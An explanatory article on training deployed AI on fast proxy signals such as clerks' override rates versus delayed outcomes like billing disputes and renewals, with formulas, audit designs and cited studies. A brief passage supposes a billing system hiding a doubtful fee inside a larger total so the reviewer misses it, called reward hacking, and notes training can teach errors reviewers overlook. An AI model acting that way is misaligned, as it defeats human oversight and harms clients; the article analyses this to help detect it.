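# Proxy Metrics and Delayed Outcomes in Training Deployed AI: Why Override Rates Can Diverge from Quality

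## Training deployed systems on early and late signals

A deployed AI system is one that people already use for real work, such as completing code, answering customers or deciding what to charge. Its developer can keep training it on records of how people respond to its output. Some responses come almost immediately, as when a programmer accepts a suggestion or a reviewer rejects a decision. The results that the developer and its customers care about, such as a bill that nobody disputes or a contract that a client renews, can take months. Because early responses are more plentiful than late results, developers mostly train on the early responses and hope that the late results will also be good.

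Suppose a company's AI system makes 10,000 billing decisions a month, each setting or adjusting a client's charge. A clerk sees every decision before it takes effect and can change it within minutes. Clients may dispute a charge over the following months. The company has 200 clients, each with a contract that comes up for renewal once a year, so the system makes about 600 decisions for each client between renewals.

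### The deployment loop

A deployed system learns from use in a cycle. Here, the system proposes a charge, and the clerk lets it through, edits it or rejects it. Software logs the clerk's response with the proposed charge and the information behind it. The developer turns the log into labels, which mark the right answer, or rewards, which score the system's answer numerically. A training run then adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely. The developer tests the new version and replaces the old one with it, and the clerk starts responding to a system that may make different mistakes.

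In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2023), Suhr and Artzi trained a software partner on feedback from people playing a cooperative computer game with it. Players typed instructions to the partner, which moved around collecting cards, and pressed a positive or negative button as they watched it move. The researchers gave an action a reward of +1 or −1 based on the presses between it and the next action, after subtracting 0.2 seconds for human reaction time. Over 11 rounds of play and retraining, the share of instructions carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points. Even with delays of only seconds, matching presses to actions was hard, and only 63.1% of actions received a reward directly. The researchers raised that to 82.2% by passing rewards back to earlier actions, since a player may not know that a turn was wrong until the path becomes clear.

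*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial version that Airbnb built for customer support. A language model offered two draft replies, and 40 support staff marked which one they preferred, whether they adopted it and why, and what information it lacked. Airbnb used their notes on more than 5,000 cases to retrain the models. Updating the models took weeks this way, compared with three months when Airbnb used separately labelled logs.

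An override is a person's rejection, reversal or change of an AI system's output before it takes effect. The override rate is the share of outputs that people override, and the acceptance rate is the share they do not. The developer can learn only from what the log records. A bare rejection shows only that the clerk thought the charge was wrong, while a corrected amount also shows what the clerk would have charged. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured the value of this extra information on a simulated bank help desk. Their system stored lessons as written rules for the model to look up and left the model itself unchanged. Its success rate reached 1.6 times the baseline when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct steps after each failure. The simulation's verdicts were always correct, whereas every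 clerk makes some mistakes.

Companies often discard the richer information in people's edits to AI drafts. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) observes that these edits, if recorded at all, end up in application code, chat threads and ticket comments. It proposes a standard record of each exact change and the reason for it.

### The case for learning after release

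Most deployed models keep the same weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour. Tablan and colleagues point out that changing the weights requires training infrastructure, can erase abilities the model had before, and calls for new evaluation and safety testing. The experience that builds up during deployment is therefore not used for training, a practice that *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes as still dominant.

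*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the fullest argument against freezing a deployed system. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards. The paper covers what it calls measurable deployment, where the world is too complex for the system to master before release but a reward signal is still available afterwards. It gives four reasons why a fixed system falls behind in this setting: the system's own actions change its surroundings, as when recommendations alter users' tastes; outside conditions shift with seasons, markets and regulations; the organisation's goals change; and situations arise that the training never covered. If a developer retrains only when performance has become unacceptable, the system goes through repeated decline and repair. The paper concludes that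 the best system in this setting never stops learning.

Their strongest commercial evidence comes from Lyft, which in 2021 deployed a system that matched drivers to riders and updated itself from the results. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Their other commercial case is the code-completion tool Cursor Tab, where the evidence is a higher acceptance rate. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports its success at Tencent as a rise in acceptance, from 25.7% to 35.7%, after a code-completion model was trained on the code that programmers finally kept.

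A completed ride is stronger evidence than an accepted line of code. The ride earns a fare, so Lyft's system learned from something close to the result the company wanted, whereas accepted code may still contain a bug. Behdin and colleagues concede that rewards can be sparse, delayed or unobservable, and they limit their thesis to cases where a trustworthy signal exists. But they list click-through rates, revenue and suggestion acceptance rates together as reliable feedback. They make a good case for continuing to learn, but they don't settle whether acceptance is a safe signal to learn from.

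### Signals from a keystroke to a renewal

A proxy, which businesses also call a leading indicator, is a quickly available measure used in place of the outcome that matters. A lagging outcome matters in itself but arrives only weeks or months later. Many organisations choose one outcome metric that they ultimately want to raise and call it their north star. For the billing company, the override rate is a proxy, disputes and renewals are lagging outcomes, and the renewal rate could be the north star.

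| Signal | Typical delay | How often it occurs | What it describes | How closely it touches value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke that accepts or rejects a suggestion | Seconds | With nearly every suggestion | One suggestion | Loosely: the user found it worth taking at that moment |
| Clerk's acceptance or override | Minutes | 10,000 times a month | One decision | Partly: one reviewer's judgement of correctness |
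| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Minutes | Rarely | One answer | Partly: the satisfaction of users who bother to rate |
| Repeated question or abandoned session | Minutes to an hour | Often, but the meaning is ambiguous | One conversation | Partly: a hint that the answer failed |
| Return visits | Days | Repeatedly for each active user | One user | Moderately: the user still finds the product worth opening |
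| Dispute | Weeks to months | For a minority of charges | One charge or invoice | Closely: it costs money and goodwill |
| Renewal | Up to a year | 200 times a year | One contract | Most closely: it is the revenue itself |

The signals differ greatly in volume. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Explicit ratings arrive just as fast but are scarce. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) collected 495 thumbs-down in three months from an internal NVIDIA assistant that received about 2,000 queries a week, or roughly one for every 50 queries. They found that users rate more readily when they are dissatisfied, so the ratings overrepresent bad experiences.

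Signals lower in the table are generally closer to value, but they describe larger units, so they are less useful to a developer who wants to correct a single decision. A signal's delay and its distance from value are not always related, as Lyft's completed rides show, but in billing they mostly are.

A developer can store early and late signals in the same record. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes training medical AI on clinicians' overrides. Each record holds the patient's condition, the system's recommendation, the clinician's response and the action taken. It also has a field for the patient's outcome, which is filled in later, for example with blood pressure at 30 days or hospitalisation within 90 days. A billing record could likewise hold the clerk's response from the first day, with any dispute or renewal added later.

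### Why developers train on the fast signals

Renewals are too few to show much. Suppose the billing company compares two versions of its system in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, and each version makes 5,000 decisions a month. If the override rate is 6% under one version and 5% under the other, a month of data gives a difference of a little over two standard errors (treating decisions as independent), which is statistically significant by the usual convention. A full year of renewals yields only 100 contracts for each version. A rise in the renewal rate from 85% to 90% would probably matter far more to the company, but it is only about one standard error, too small to distinguish from chance.

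A renewal is also hard to trace to any one decision. It follows about 600 charges, and the client will also have weighed the price, the service and its own budget. Singh and colleagues face the same difficulty, though with a shorter delay and a single recommendation. A patient who went to hospital after a doctor overrode the system might have gone even if the doctor had followed the recommendation. They conclude that outcome data need to be analysed with causal inference methods before anyone uses them to train or check a model.

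Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent as often as every five hours, which would be about 1,750 versions a year. Even if the billing company updated its system only once a week, the 600 decisions behind each renewal would be spread across 52 versions, or about a dozen per version. The company would have replaced nearly all of those versions by the time the client signed or left.

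Data from earlier versions of a model can still be useful. The usual reinforcement-learning methods estimate how to improve a model from its own recent output, so older data can bias the estimate. Suhr and Artzi reused earlier rounds by weighting each old action by the ratio of its probability under the current version to its probability under the version that took it, capped at one. This works for a reward that belongs to a single action. For a renewal, the equivalent correction would multiply some 600 such ratios, and the product can vary enormously even when each ratio is close to one.

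The same mismatch affects product testing at large internet companies. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments at these platforms typically last between three days and three months, but the companies monitor their priority business outcomes quarterly or annually. The participants agreed that it would be infeasible to wait for those outcomes in each experiment. They gave subscription renewals as one example of a result that is hard to measure in ordinary experiments.

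Fast signals also have gaps, because a user normally judges only one attempt at a task. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, found that training on that one attempt can leave better approaches untried. Their remedy is to generate further attempts and have the model score them, using the user's real verdict as a reference point. A more common remedy is a reward model, which developers train to predict a score, such as a user's approval, and then use to train another model. A billing company could train one to predict whether the clerk would accept a charge. This would supply a score for every possible charge, but each score would only be a prediction of the clerk's judgement.

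The delay before feedback may grow for some products. Jackson and colleagues usually receive feedback within an hour of a suggested edit, but they expect coding agents to work alone for longer. Feedback would then become "less frequent but also crisper", because the user would be judging finished work. This would make the early signal a better measure of value, though still a much weaker one than a renewal.

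### When a better proxy means a better outcome

Let *P*(π) be the average value of the proxy when version π of a system is in use, and *V*(π) the average value of the lagging outcome, both scored so that higher is better. For the billing company, *P* is the acceptance rate and *V* is the renewal rate. The company replaces π with π′ because *P*(π′) > *P*(π). Under what conditions does this imply that *V*(π′) > *V*(π)?

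A correlation in past data does not show that raising an early signal will improve a later outcome. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, recounts a rule from the early years of Slack, the workplace messaging service, whose founder said that 93% of teams that had exchanged 2,000 messages were still using the product. The count helped identify teams that had taken to Slack, but a feature that pushed reluctant teams past 2,000 messages would not necessarily have kept them. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but the old relationship with day 60 may no longer hold, because the company has changed what brings people back.

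Measures can also diverge when a developer trains on one of them. At Airbnb, training on the replies that staff clearly preferred raised a helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered a score for correct citations from 0.123 to 0.109. Zhao and colleagues then kept only the preferred replies that staff had also adopted, which brought helpfulness to 0.718 and citations to 0.137, both above the starting point. Both scores were available quickly, so the team could see the trade-off and adjust.

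The billing company would have no such warning. A new version might reduce overrides by making fewer mistakes, which should also benefit clients. Or it might combine a doubtful fee with others into a larger total, where the clerk is less likely to notice it. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that doesn't serve its purpose. In either case the override rate falls in the first month, and the company has to wait for disputes to find out which has happened.

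## What an override rate measures

The billing company needs three quantities to tell whether overrides have fallen because the system makes fewer mistakes or because the clerk catches fewer. The error rate, *e*, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the clerk overrides. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the clerk overrides.

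### The formula

Every override lands on either a wrong output or a correct one. Wrong outputs are a share *e* of the total, and the reviewer overrides a share *d* of them. Correct outputs are the remaining 1 − *e*, and the reviewer overrides a share *f* of those. Writing *r* for the override rate and adding the two parts gives

*r* = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

A wrong output that the reviewer accepts is a missed error, and it takes effect. Missed errors make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all outputs. Clients may later dispute these errors, but they never see a wrong charge that the clerk corrected.

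Suppose that in March the system gets 10% of its 10,000 charges wrong, and the clerk overrides 80% of the wrong charges and 2% of the correct ones. By September the system gets 15% of charges wrong, and its mistakes have become harder to spot. The clerk now overrides 40% of the wrong charges and 1% of the correct ones.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong charges | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrong charges that the clerk overrides | 800 | 600 |
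| Missed errors | 200 | 900 |
| Correct charges that the clerk overrides | 180 | 85 |
| All overrides | 980 | 685 |
| Override rate | 9.8% | 6.85% |

The override rate has fallen by 30% while missed errors have more than quadrupled. A manager who watched only the override rate would conclude that the system had improved. Checking whether the overrides were justified would reinforce that mistake, because the share of overrides made on wrong charges rose from 82% in March to 88% in September.

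The override rate is a reasonable guide as long as the reviewer behaves the same way throughout. If *d* and *f* stay constant, each extra percentage point of error adds *d* − *f* points to the override rate, which is 0.78 at the March values. Rearranging the formula then gives the error rate:

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

But the company would have to know that *d* and *f* had not changed. If it applied the March values to September's override rate, it would estimate that the system got 6.2% of charges wrong, when the true figure is 15%.

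### Why the rate alone cannot reveal the error rate

The formula has three unknowns, but the company observes only one number. It would also see March's 980 overrides if the system got 2% of charges wrong and a fussy clerk overrode 90% of the wrong charges and about 8% of the correct ones. It would see the same number if the system got 30% wrong and an inattentive clerk overrode 30% of the wrong charges and about 1% of the correct ones. The fussy clerk would let 20 errors through, and the inattentive clerk 2,100.

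Data on a million decisions would give a very precise estimate of the override rate but leave the error rate as uncertain as before. Assuming that the clerk has some skill, meaning that the detection rate *d* is greater than the false-override rate *f*, is not enough either. Whatever the error rate, a *d* slightly above the override rate and an *f* slightly below it can produce the override rate that the company sees.

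### Auditing what reviewers accept

The company can get the missing information by checking charges that the clerk accepted. Each month it draws a random sample of them and gives it to a second reviewer, who works out each charge from the contract and the usage records without seeing the system's figure or the clerk's decision. Mixing in a random sample of overridden charges stops the second reviewer from guessing what the clerk did, and also shows how many of the overrides were justified.

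Let *m* be the share of accepted charges that turn out to be wrong, and *q* the share of overrides that turn out to be justified. The wrong charges that the clerk caught are *r*·*q* of the total and the missed errors are (1 − *r*)·*m*, so

*e* = *r*·*q* + (1 − *r*)·*m*

The detection rate is then *r*·*q* / *e*, and the false-override rate is *r*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *e*). In the billing example, an accurate audit would find about 2.2% of accepted charges wrong in March and 9.7% in September, showing the decline that did not appear in the override rate.

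The size of the audit depends on how small a change the company wants to catch. Suppose it compares two months using the conventional 5% significance level, and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of accepted charges to check in each month is roughly

*n* = 10.5 × [*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) + *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)] / (*m*₂ − *m*₁)²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares that are wrong in the two months. A rise from 2.2% to 9.7% takes about 200 charges a month, or some 33 hours of work at ten minutes each. A rise from 2.2% to 3.2% takes about 5,500, which is more than half of all the charges the clerk accepts. A modest audit therefore guards against a sharp deterioration but can easily miss a slow one, unless the company pools several months. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If an audit of 300 charges finds no errors, the true share could still be as high as 1%, or about 90 missed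 errors a month.

The second reviewer should work blind because seeing an answer changes people's judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which 1,229 people made 41,809 two-way choices, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, a video was faked or a hotel review was genuine. When the AI was wrong, people who had its advice were about five percentage points less accurate than people who judged without it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

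A second reviewer who works blind can still be wrong, however. Berger and colleagues also simulated having a second person, who had seen no advice, settle disagreements between the first person and the AI. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead a machine often mislead people as well, so an audit by one person will miss some errors. It can also count correct charges as errors. If the second reviewer wrongly faulted 2% of correct charges, March's figure would rise from 2.2% to 4.2%. Asking a third person to settle disputed charges would reduce this problem.

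Some hospital studies come close to a full audit. Prescribing software warns doctors about doses, allergies and other risks, and a doctor who keeps the original prescription has overridden the warning. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review the patient records behind 382 such alerts in a Seoul emergency department. The panel judged 354 of the alerts wrong for the patient. Doctors had overridden 340 of those, along with 15 of the 28 correct alerts. In the formula, *e* was 92.7%, *d* was 96.0% and *f* was 53.6%, giving an override rate of 92.9%. Most of the overrides were of wrong alerts, but the doctors also dismissed more than half of the correct ones.

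The researchers chose 20 types of alert that doctors often override, so these figures don't describe the hospital's alerts in general. The panel members agreed only moderately about which alerts were correct, with a kappa of 0.47 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

The same study found that software can miscount overrides. The log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but in most of those cases a doctor had reissued the same prescription within 48 hours. The researchers' previous study used only log data and reported an override rate of 61.9%. Some of the difference between the two studies' rates comes from the choice of alerts and a change in the hospital's drug database, but Park and colleagues attribute part of it to overrides that the log missed.

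A company can also measure the detection rate directly by planting wrong outputs and counting how many the reviewer overrides. The billing company would need to intercept any planted charge the clerk let through. With 100 planted charges, it could estimate a detection rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, planted errors in a code-completion tool called Clover, which occasionally suggested a line that conflicted with what the student was trying to write, such as one that counted down instead of up. Among 55 students on a first-year programming course, those who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing the Tab key also accepted many more of the planted errors (a rank correlation of 0.73) and did no better on the task (−0.10).

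The 0.73 is partly automatic, since someone who accepts nearly everything will accept the planted errors too. But every student used the same underlying model, so their acceptance rates probably differed more because of how they worked than because of the quality of their suggestions. The study covers one class and one programming problem, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The study also found that students edited or deleted about half of the suggestions immediately after pressing Tab, so a log that counted every press as an acceptance would have made the tool look far more successful than it was.

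### What moves the rate when the system stays the same

A clerk who suspects a mistake still has to decide whether correcting it is worth the trouble. Let *p* be the clerk's estimate of the probability that a charge is wrong. Let *L* be the harm to the clerk from letting a wrong charge through and *k* the burden on the clerk of making a correction, measured on the same scale. Overriding is worthwhile when *p*·*L* exceeds *k*, which means *p* exceeds *k*/*L*. Anything that raises *k* or lowers *L* leads the clerk to accept more charges, right and wrong, so *d* and *f* both fall. If the company starts requiring a written reason for each correction, the override rate will probably drop even though the system has not changed.

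Time pressure limits how much the clerk can find out before deciding. A clerk who reviews 10,000 charges in a 160-hour month has 58 seconds for each, which leaves little time to open a contract. If the company's volume doubles and it hires nobody, many wrong charges will no longer look suspicious. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people rely more on algorithms when they have to decide quickly.

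Defaults and incentives can also affect whether people accept a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default action and assume that departing from it has a downside for the decision-maker, such as the consequences a doctor fears for deviating from a recommended procedure. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges being less liable for a mistake that the algorithm also made, which in the billing example would mean a lower *L*. A screen with "accept" already selected could also increase acceptance by making it the easier choice.

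A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how seeing an algorithm's recommendation affects judges' decisions. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime if released, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares 948 cases in which the judge saw the assessment with 943 in which the judge did not. Judges departed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when they had not seen it and about 25% when they had. Seeing the recommendation made judges agree with it more often but did not change their rate of wrong decisions.

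Habit can raise or lower the override rate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms make overriding automatic, so clinicians dismiss true alarms too. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers who had triggered more than 20 kidney-related alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. Habituation would produce this pattern, though the two groups may also have treated different patients.

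Most billing outputs are correct, so clerks get into the habit of accepting them. A better system may strengthen that habit. Dell'Acqua found in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance, an effect that came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Suppose the billing system's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the clerk relaxes and the detection rate drops from 80% to 50%. With *f* still at 2%, overrides fall from 980 to 440, but missed errors rise from 200 to 250, so clients would be worse off with the better system. Training can also lower detection more directly if it teaches the system to make mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

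The override rate can change when the mix of cases changes, even if people treat each kind of case the same way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one, for an overall rate of 18%. Recommendations to detain made up about 16% of cases. If they had made up 30%, judges with the same habits would have overridden about 25% overall. The billing company should therefore compare override rates within each type of charge, since a month with more unusual contracts could raise the overall rate by itself.

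Reviewers also bring their own knowledge and preferences. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) divides the influences on a judge into recorded facts that an algorithm also has; relevant facts that only the judge can see, such as remorse; and noise, such as fatigue. A billing clerk may know that a client negotiated a discount by phone, and so be right to override the full charge even though nothing in the system's data indicates the discount. Another clerk may override correct charges simply out of dislike for large increases.

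Noise can also vary over time. Angelova and colleagues found that less skilled judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

If the company has estimated *d* and *f* from an audit, it can separate a clerk's ability from the clerk's willingness to override. Berger and colleagues do this with signal detection theory, which treats a reviewer as someone trying to pick out a signal, here an error, from a noisy background. Let *z*(*x*) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share *x* of the curve below it. Their two measures, rewritten for overrides, are

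discrimination = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*)

bias = ½ [*z*(*d*) + *z*(*f*)]

Higher discrimination means the reviewer is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Bias is positive when the reviewer leans towards overriding and negative when the reviewer leans towards accepting. Between March and September, the clerk's discrimination fell from 2.9 to 2.1 and bias went from −0.6 to −1.3, so the clerk became worse at recognising errors and also readier to accept outputs. The company might address the lower discrimination by giving the clerk more time or better information. Making corrections easier would better suit the change in bias.

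### Whether people override the right outputs

The experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled suggest that people often override correct advice. When a person's own answer conflicted with the AI's, the person adopted correct advice in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. People mostly kept their own answer whether the advice was right or wrong, so the 80% figure isn't good evidence that they could detect wrong advice.

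The 80% detection rate also leaves out cases where the person had made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to override it. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, made up of 13% where the person initially disagreed with it and about 10% where the person had made the same mistake. On these averages, people detected roughly 45% of the AI's mistakes. Adding explanations to the AI's advice did not clearly improve people's overall ability to tell good advice from bad. A billing clerk may do worse, because many of the participants had already given their own answer, while a clerk who starts from the system's figure has not.

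Field studies can compare overrides with expert review or with later results. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. All five studies that examined harm to patients from drugs linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

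A high override rate can accompany either good or bad judgement. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care providers overrode 60% of alerts about drug interactions, and 68% of the overrides that experts checked were appropriate. Providers overrode 78% of kidney-related alerts, but only 29% of the checked overrides were appropriate. The drug-interaction sample came from the 62 providers with the highest override rates, so even people who override often can be right most of the time.

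*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found that managers who overrode a hiring test more often had worse results. The study covered 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could override it by hiring a lower-rated applicant when a higher-rated one was available. On average, they made 22% of the possible exceptions. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed 6–7% less time. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew better, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

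Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were giving up length of service to get higher output per hour, though they had output data for only a quarter of hires. Managers sometimes passed over applicants rated yellow or green in favour of someone rated red, then hired them in a later month. These applicants stayed 12–14% longer than the red-rated workers hired ahead of them.

The main weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overridden the test. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this should happen less often. The managers did not supervise the people they hired, so they may have had little chance to learn from mistakes. The researchers also caution that discretion may be worth more in skilled jobs.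 In their model, a manager makes more exceptions when biased and also when better informed, so the number of exceptions alone does not show whether a manager is biased or well informed.

The bail study found much the same on average, but an important minority differed. Using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues compared the rate at which each judge's released defendants missed court or were rearrested with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated those missing outcomes from the court's almost random assignment of cases to judges.

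The judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% outperformed it. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so nobody could have told them apart by their override rates. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the unskilled ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

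Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) tested how profits at a car-parts retailer changed when merchants could override a decision-making tool. Overrides significantly reduced profitability overall. However, the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that past sales are less useful for predicting demand when it is changing, so a merchant's knowledge of the market can help more.

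Human judgment did better in the Dane County trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the assessment's recommendation would have produced more wrong decisions than the judges made, whether or not the judges had seen the recommendation. The difference was statistically significant for missed court dates and for new violent crime. In particular, following the recommendations would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended if released without bail.

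This seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic study because the two made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the share of defendants released constant, so they measured only how well judges and the algorithm ranked people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued, including how strict they were. A judge can improve on an overly strict algorithm without predicting any better what a particular person will do. Similarly, a clerk's overrides might mean that the billing system applies late fees too readily, even if it correctly identifies which clients pay late.

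College advising offers some further evidence that people can add information. Georgia State University gave 520 students intensive advising, supported by software that flagged those at risk, and compared them with 517 who had ordinary advising. Grades and graduation rates improved. Schechtman and colleagues analysed records of 5,269 meetings between the first group and their advisers. They tested whether advisers' actions were related to students' later results after accounting for the information available to an algorithm, and estimated that two out of three were. The advisers' notes often mention money problems and personal circumstances.

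This is only indirect evidence about overrides, because the advisers were deciding how to help students, not whether to accept a proposed decision. An adviser with expertise would pass the test, but passing does not prove expertise, because an adviser can respond to something real without helping the student. The researchers also lacked the software's risk scores and had to rely on students' recorded characteristics.

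Overrides are therefore most worth learning from when reviewers have relevant information that the system lacks. The billing company could ask clerks to record what they knew when they made each correction, and audit whether it justified the change. It might also give more weight to its better clerks, but identifying them takes a lot of data. Angelova and colleagues averaged about 600 cases per judge and still could not reliably rate individual judges. The company has an easier task, since a second reviewer can usually work out what a charge should have been. By auditing about 230 of one clerk's overrides, it could estimate to within five percentage points the share that were justified. It would still need to audit the charges that the clerk accepted to find out how many errors the clerk missed.

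## Why disputes and renewals are late and incomplete measures

The billing company could wait for clients to find the errors instead of paying for audits. Disputes cost nothing to collect, and they come from people with money at stake. But they arrive late, many errors never lead to a dispute, and clients can dispute only the charges they receive. Renewals come even later and depend on many things besides billing.

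### Disputes that have not arrived yet

A client who has not disputed a charge may still do so next month. Statisticians call such a case censored because observation ended before anyone knew the result. A company that counts it as a charge nobody will dispute makes every new version of its system look good at first.

Take the 10,000 charges from March and the 10,000 from September, and suppose for simplicity that the company sends out each batch on a single day. The clerk missed 200 errors in the March batch and 900 in the September batch. Suppose also that clients eventually dispute 40% of missed errors and no correct charges, after delays that follow an exponential distribution with an average of 60 days. Under that distribution, a dispute that is still to come has the same chance of arriving on any given day, however long ago the charge went out. The share of eventual disputes that have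 arrived after *t* days is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/60)

| Days since the charges went out | Share of disputes that have arrived | March version | September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 12 | 55 |
| 30 | 39% | 31 | 142 |
| 60 | 63% | 51 | 228 |
| 180 | 95% | 76 | 342 |
| Eventually | 100% | 80 | 360 |

Ten days after the September charges go out, the company has received only about 55 disputes over them. A manager who compares that with the final March total of 80 would conclude that disputes had fallen by nearly a third. The September total does not pass 80 until about day 15.

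The simplest remedy is to compare the two batches at the same age, which gives 12 disputes against 55. The company can also estimate the final total by dividing the 55 disputes so far by 0.154, the share it expects to have arrived, which gives about 360. This estimate is rough because the day-ten count could easily have been 41 or 70 by chance. That would put the final total anywhere from about 265 to 455, though even 265 is more than three times the March figure.

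Advertisers face the same problem when they count conversions, which are purchases or other actions that an advertisement is meant to produce. Google's *Find out how long it takes for your customers to convert* says that conversions may appear in reports up to 90 days after the click, so recent performance can look weaker than past performance. This delay makes a new campaign look too weak. Late disputes have the opposite effect on a new billing system, which looks too good until they arrive.

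The error also gets into training data. If the company labelled every charge still undisputed after ten days as acceptable, it would mislabel 305 of the 360 September charges that clients were going to dispute. Waiting until 95% of disputes had arrived would take six months.

### Estimating whether a dispute will come, and when

Much of the work on this problem comes from online advertising. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) dealt with conversions that could happen up to a month after a user saw an advertisement. Chapelle trained two models together, one to predict whether a conversion would ever happen and the other to predict how long it would take.

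For billing, the first model gives *p*(*x*), the probability that the client will eventually dispute a charge with features *x*, such as the amount, the type of fee and the client's history. Chapelle used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The second model describes how long a dispute takes to arrive, if there is one. It assumes an exponential distribution whose daily rate, λ(*x*), can also depend on the features, so some kinds of dispute can arrive sooner than others.

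Each record then contributes to the fit according to what the company has seen. For a charge that the client disputed after *d* days, the two models together give a probability density of

*p*(*x*) · λ(*x*) · exp(−λ(*x*)·*d*)

A charge that is *e* days old with no dispute could be one that the client will never dispute, or one that the client has yet to dispute. Adding the two possibilities gives

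1 − *p*(*x*) + *p*(*x*) · exp(−λ(*x*)·*e*)

The developer fits both models together by choosing the parameters that make the full set of records most probable, then discards the delay model and keeps the one that predicts whether a dispute will occur.

Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, fit a model of this kind by alternating between two steps. They first use the current models to estimate the chance that each unconverted case will still convert. In the billing example this is

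*p*·exp(−λ*e*) / [1 − *p* + *p*·exp(−λ*e*)]

They then refit the models, splitting each such case between conversion and non-conversion in those proportions, and repeat until the estimates settle. With September's figures, *p* is 3.6% on average. The chance that an undisputed charge will still bring a dispute is 3.1% after ten days, 1.4% after 60 days and 0.2% after 180 days. The company therefore learns almost nothing from ten days without a dispute, but after six months it can be nearly sure that none will come.

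The training data for the two models must include some old charges. Suppose clients were going to raise 720 disputes after an average of 120 days, instead of 360 after an average of 60. The company would receive about 58 disputes in the first ten days instead of 55, and could tell the two situations apart only after the flow of disputes had had time to slow down.

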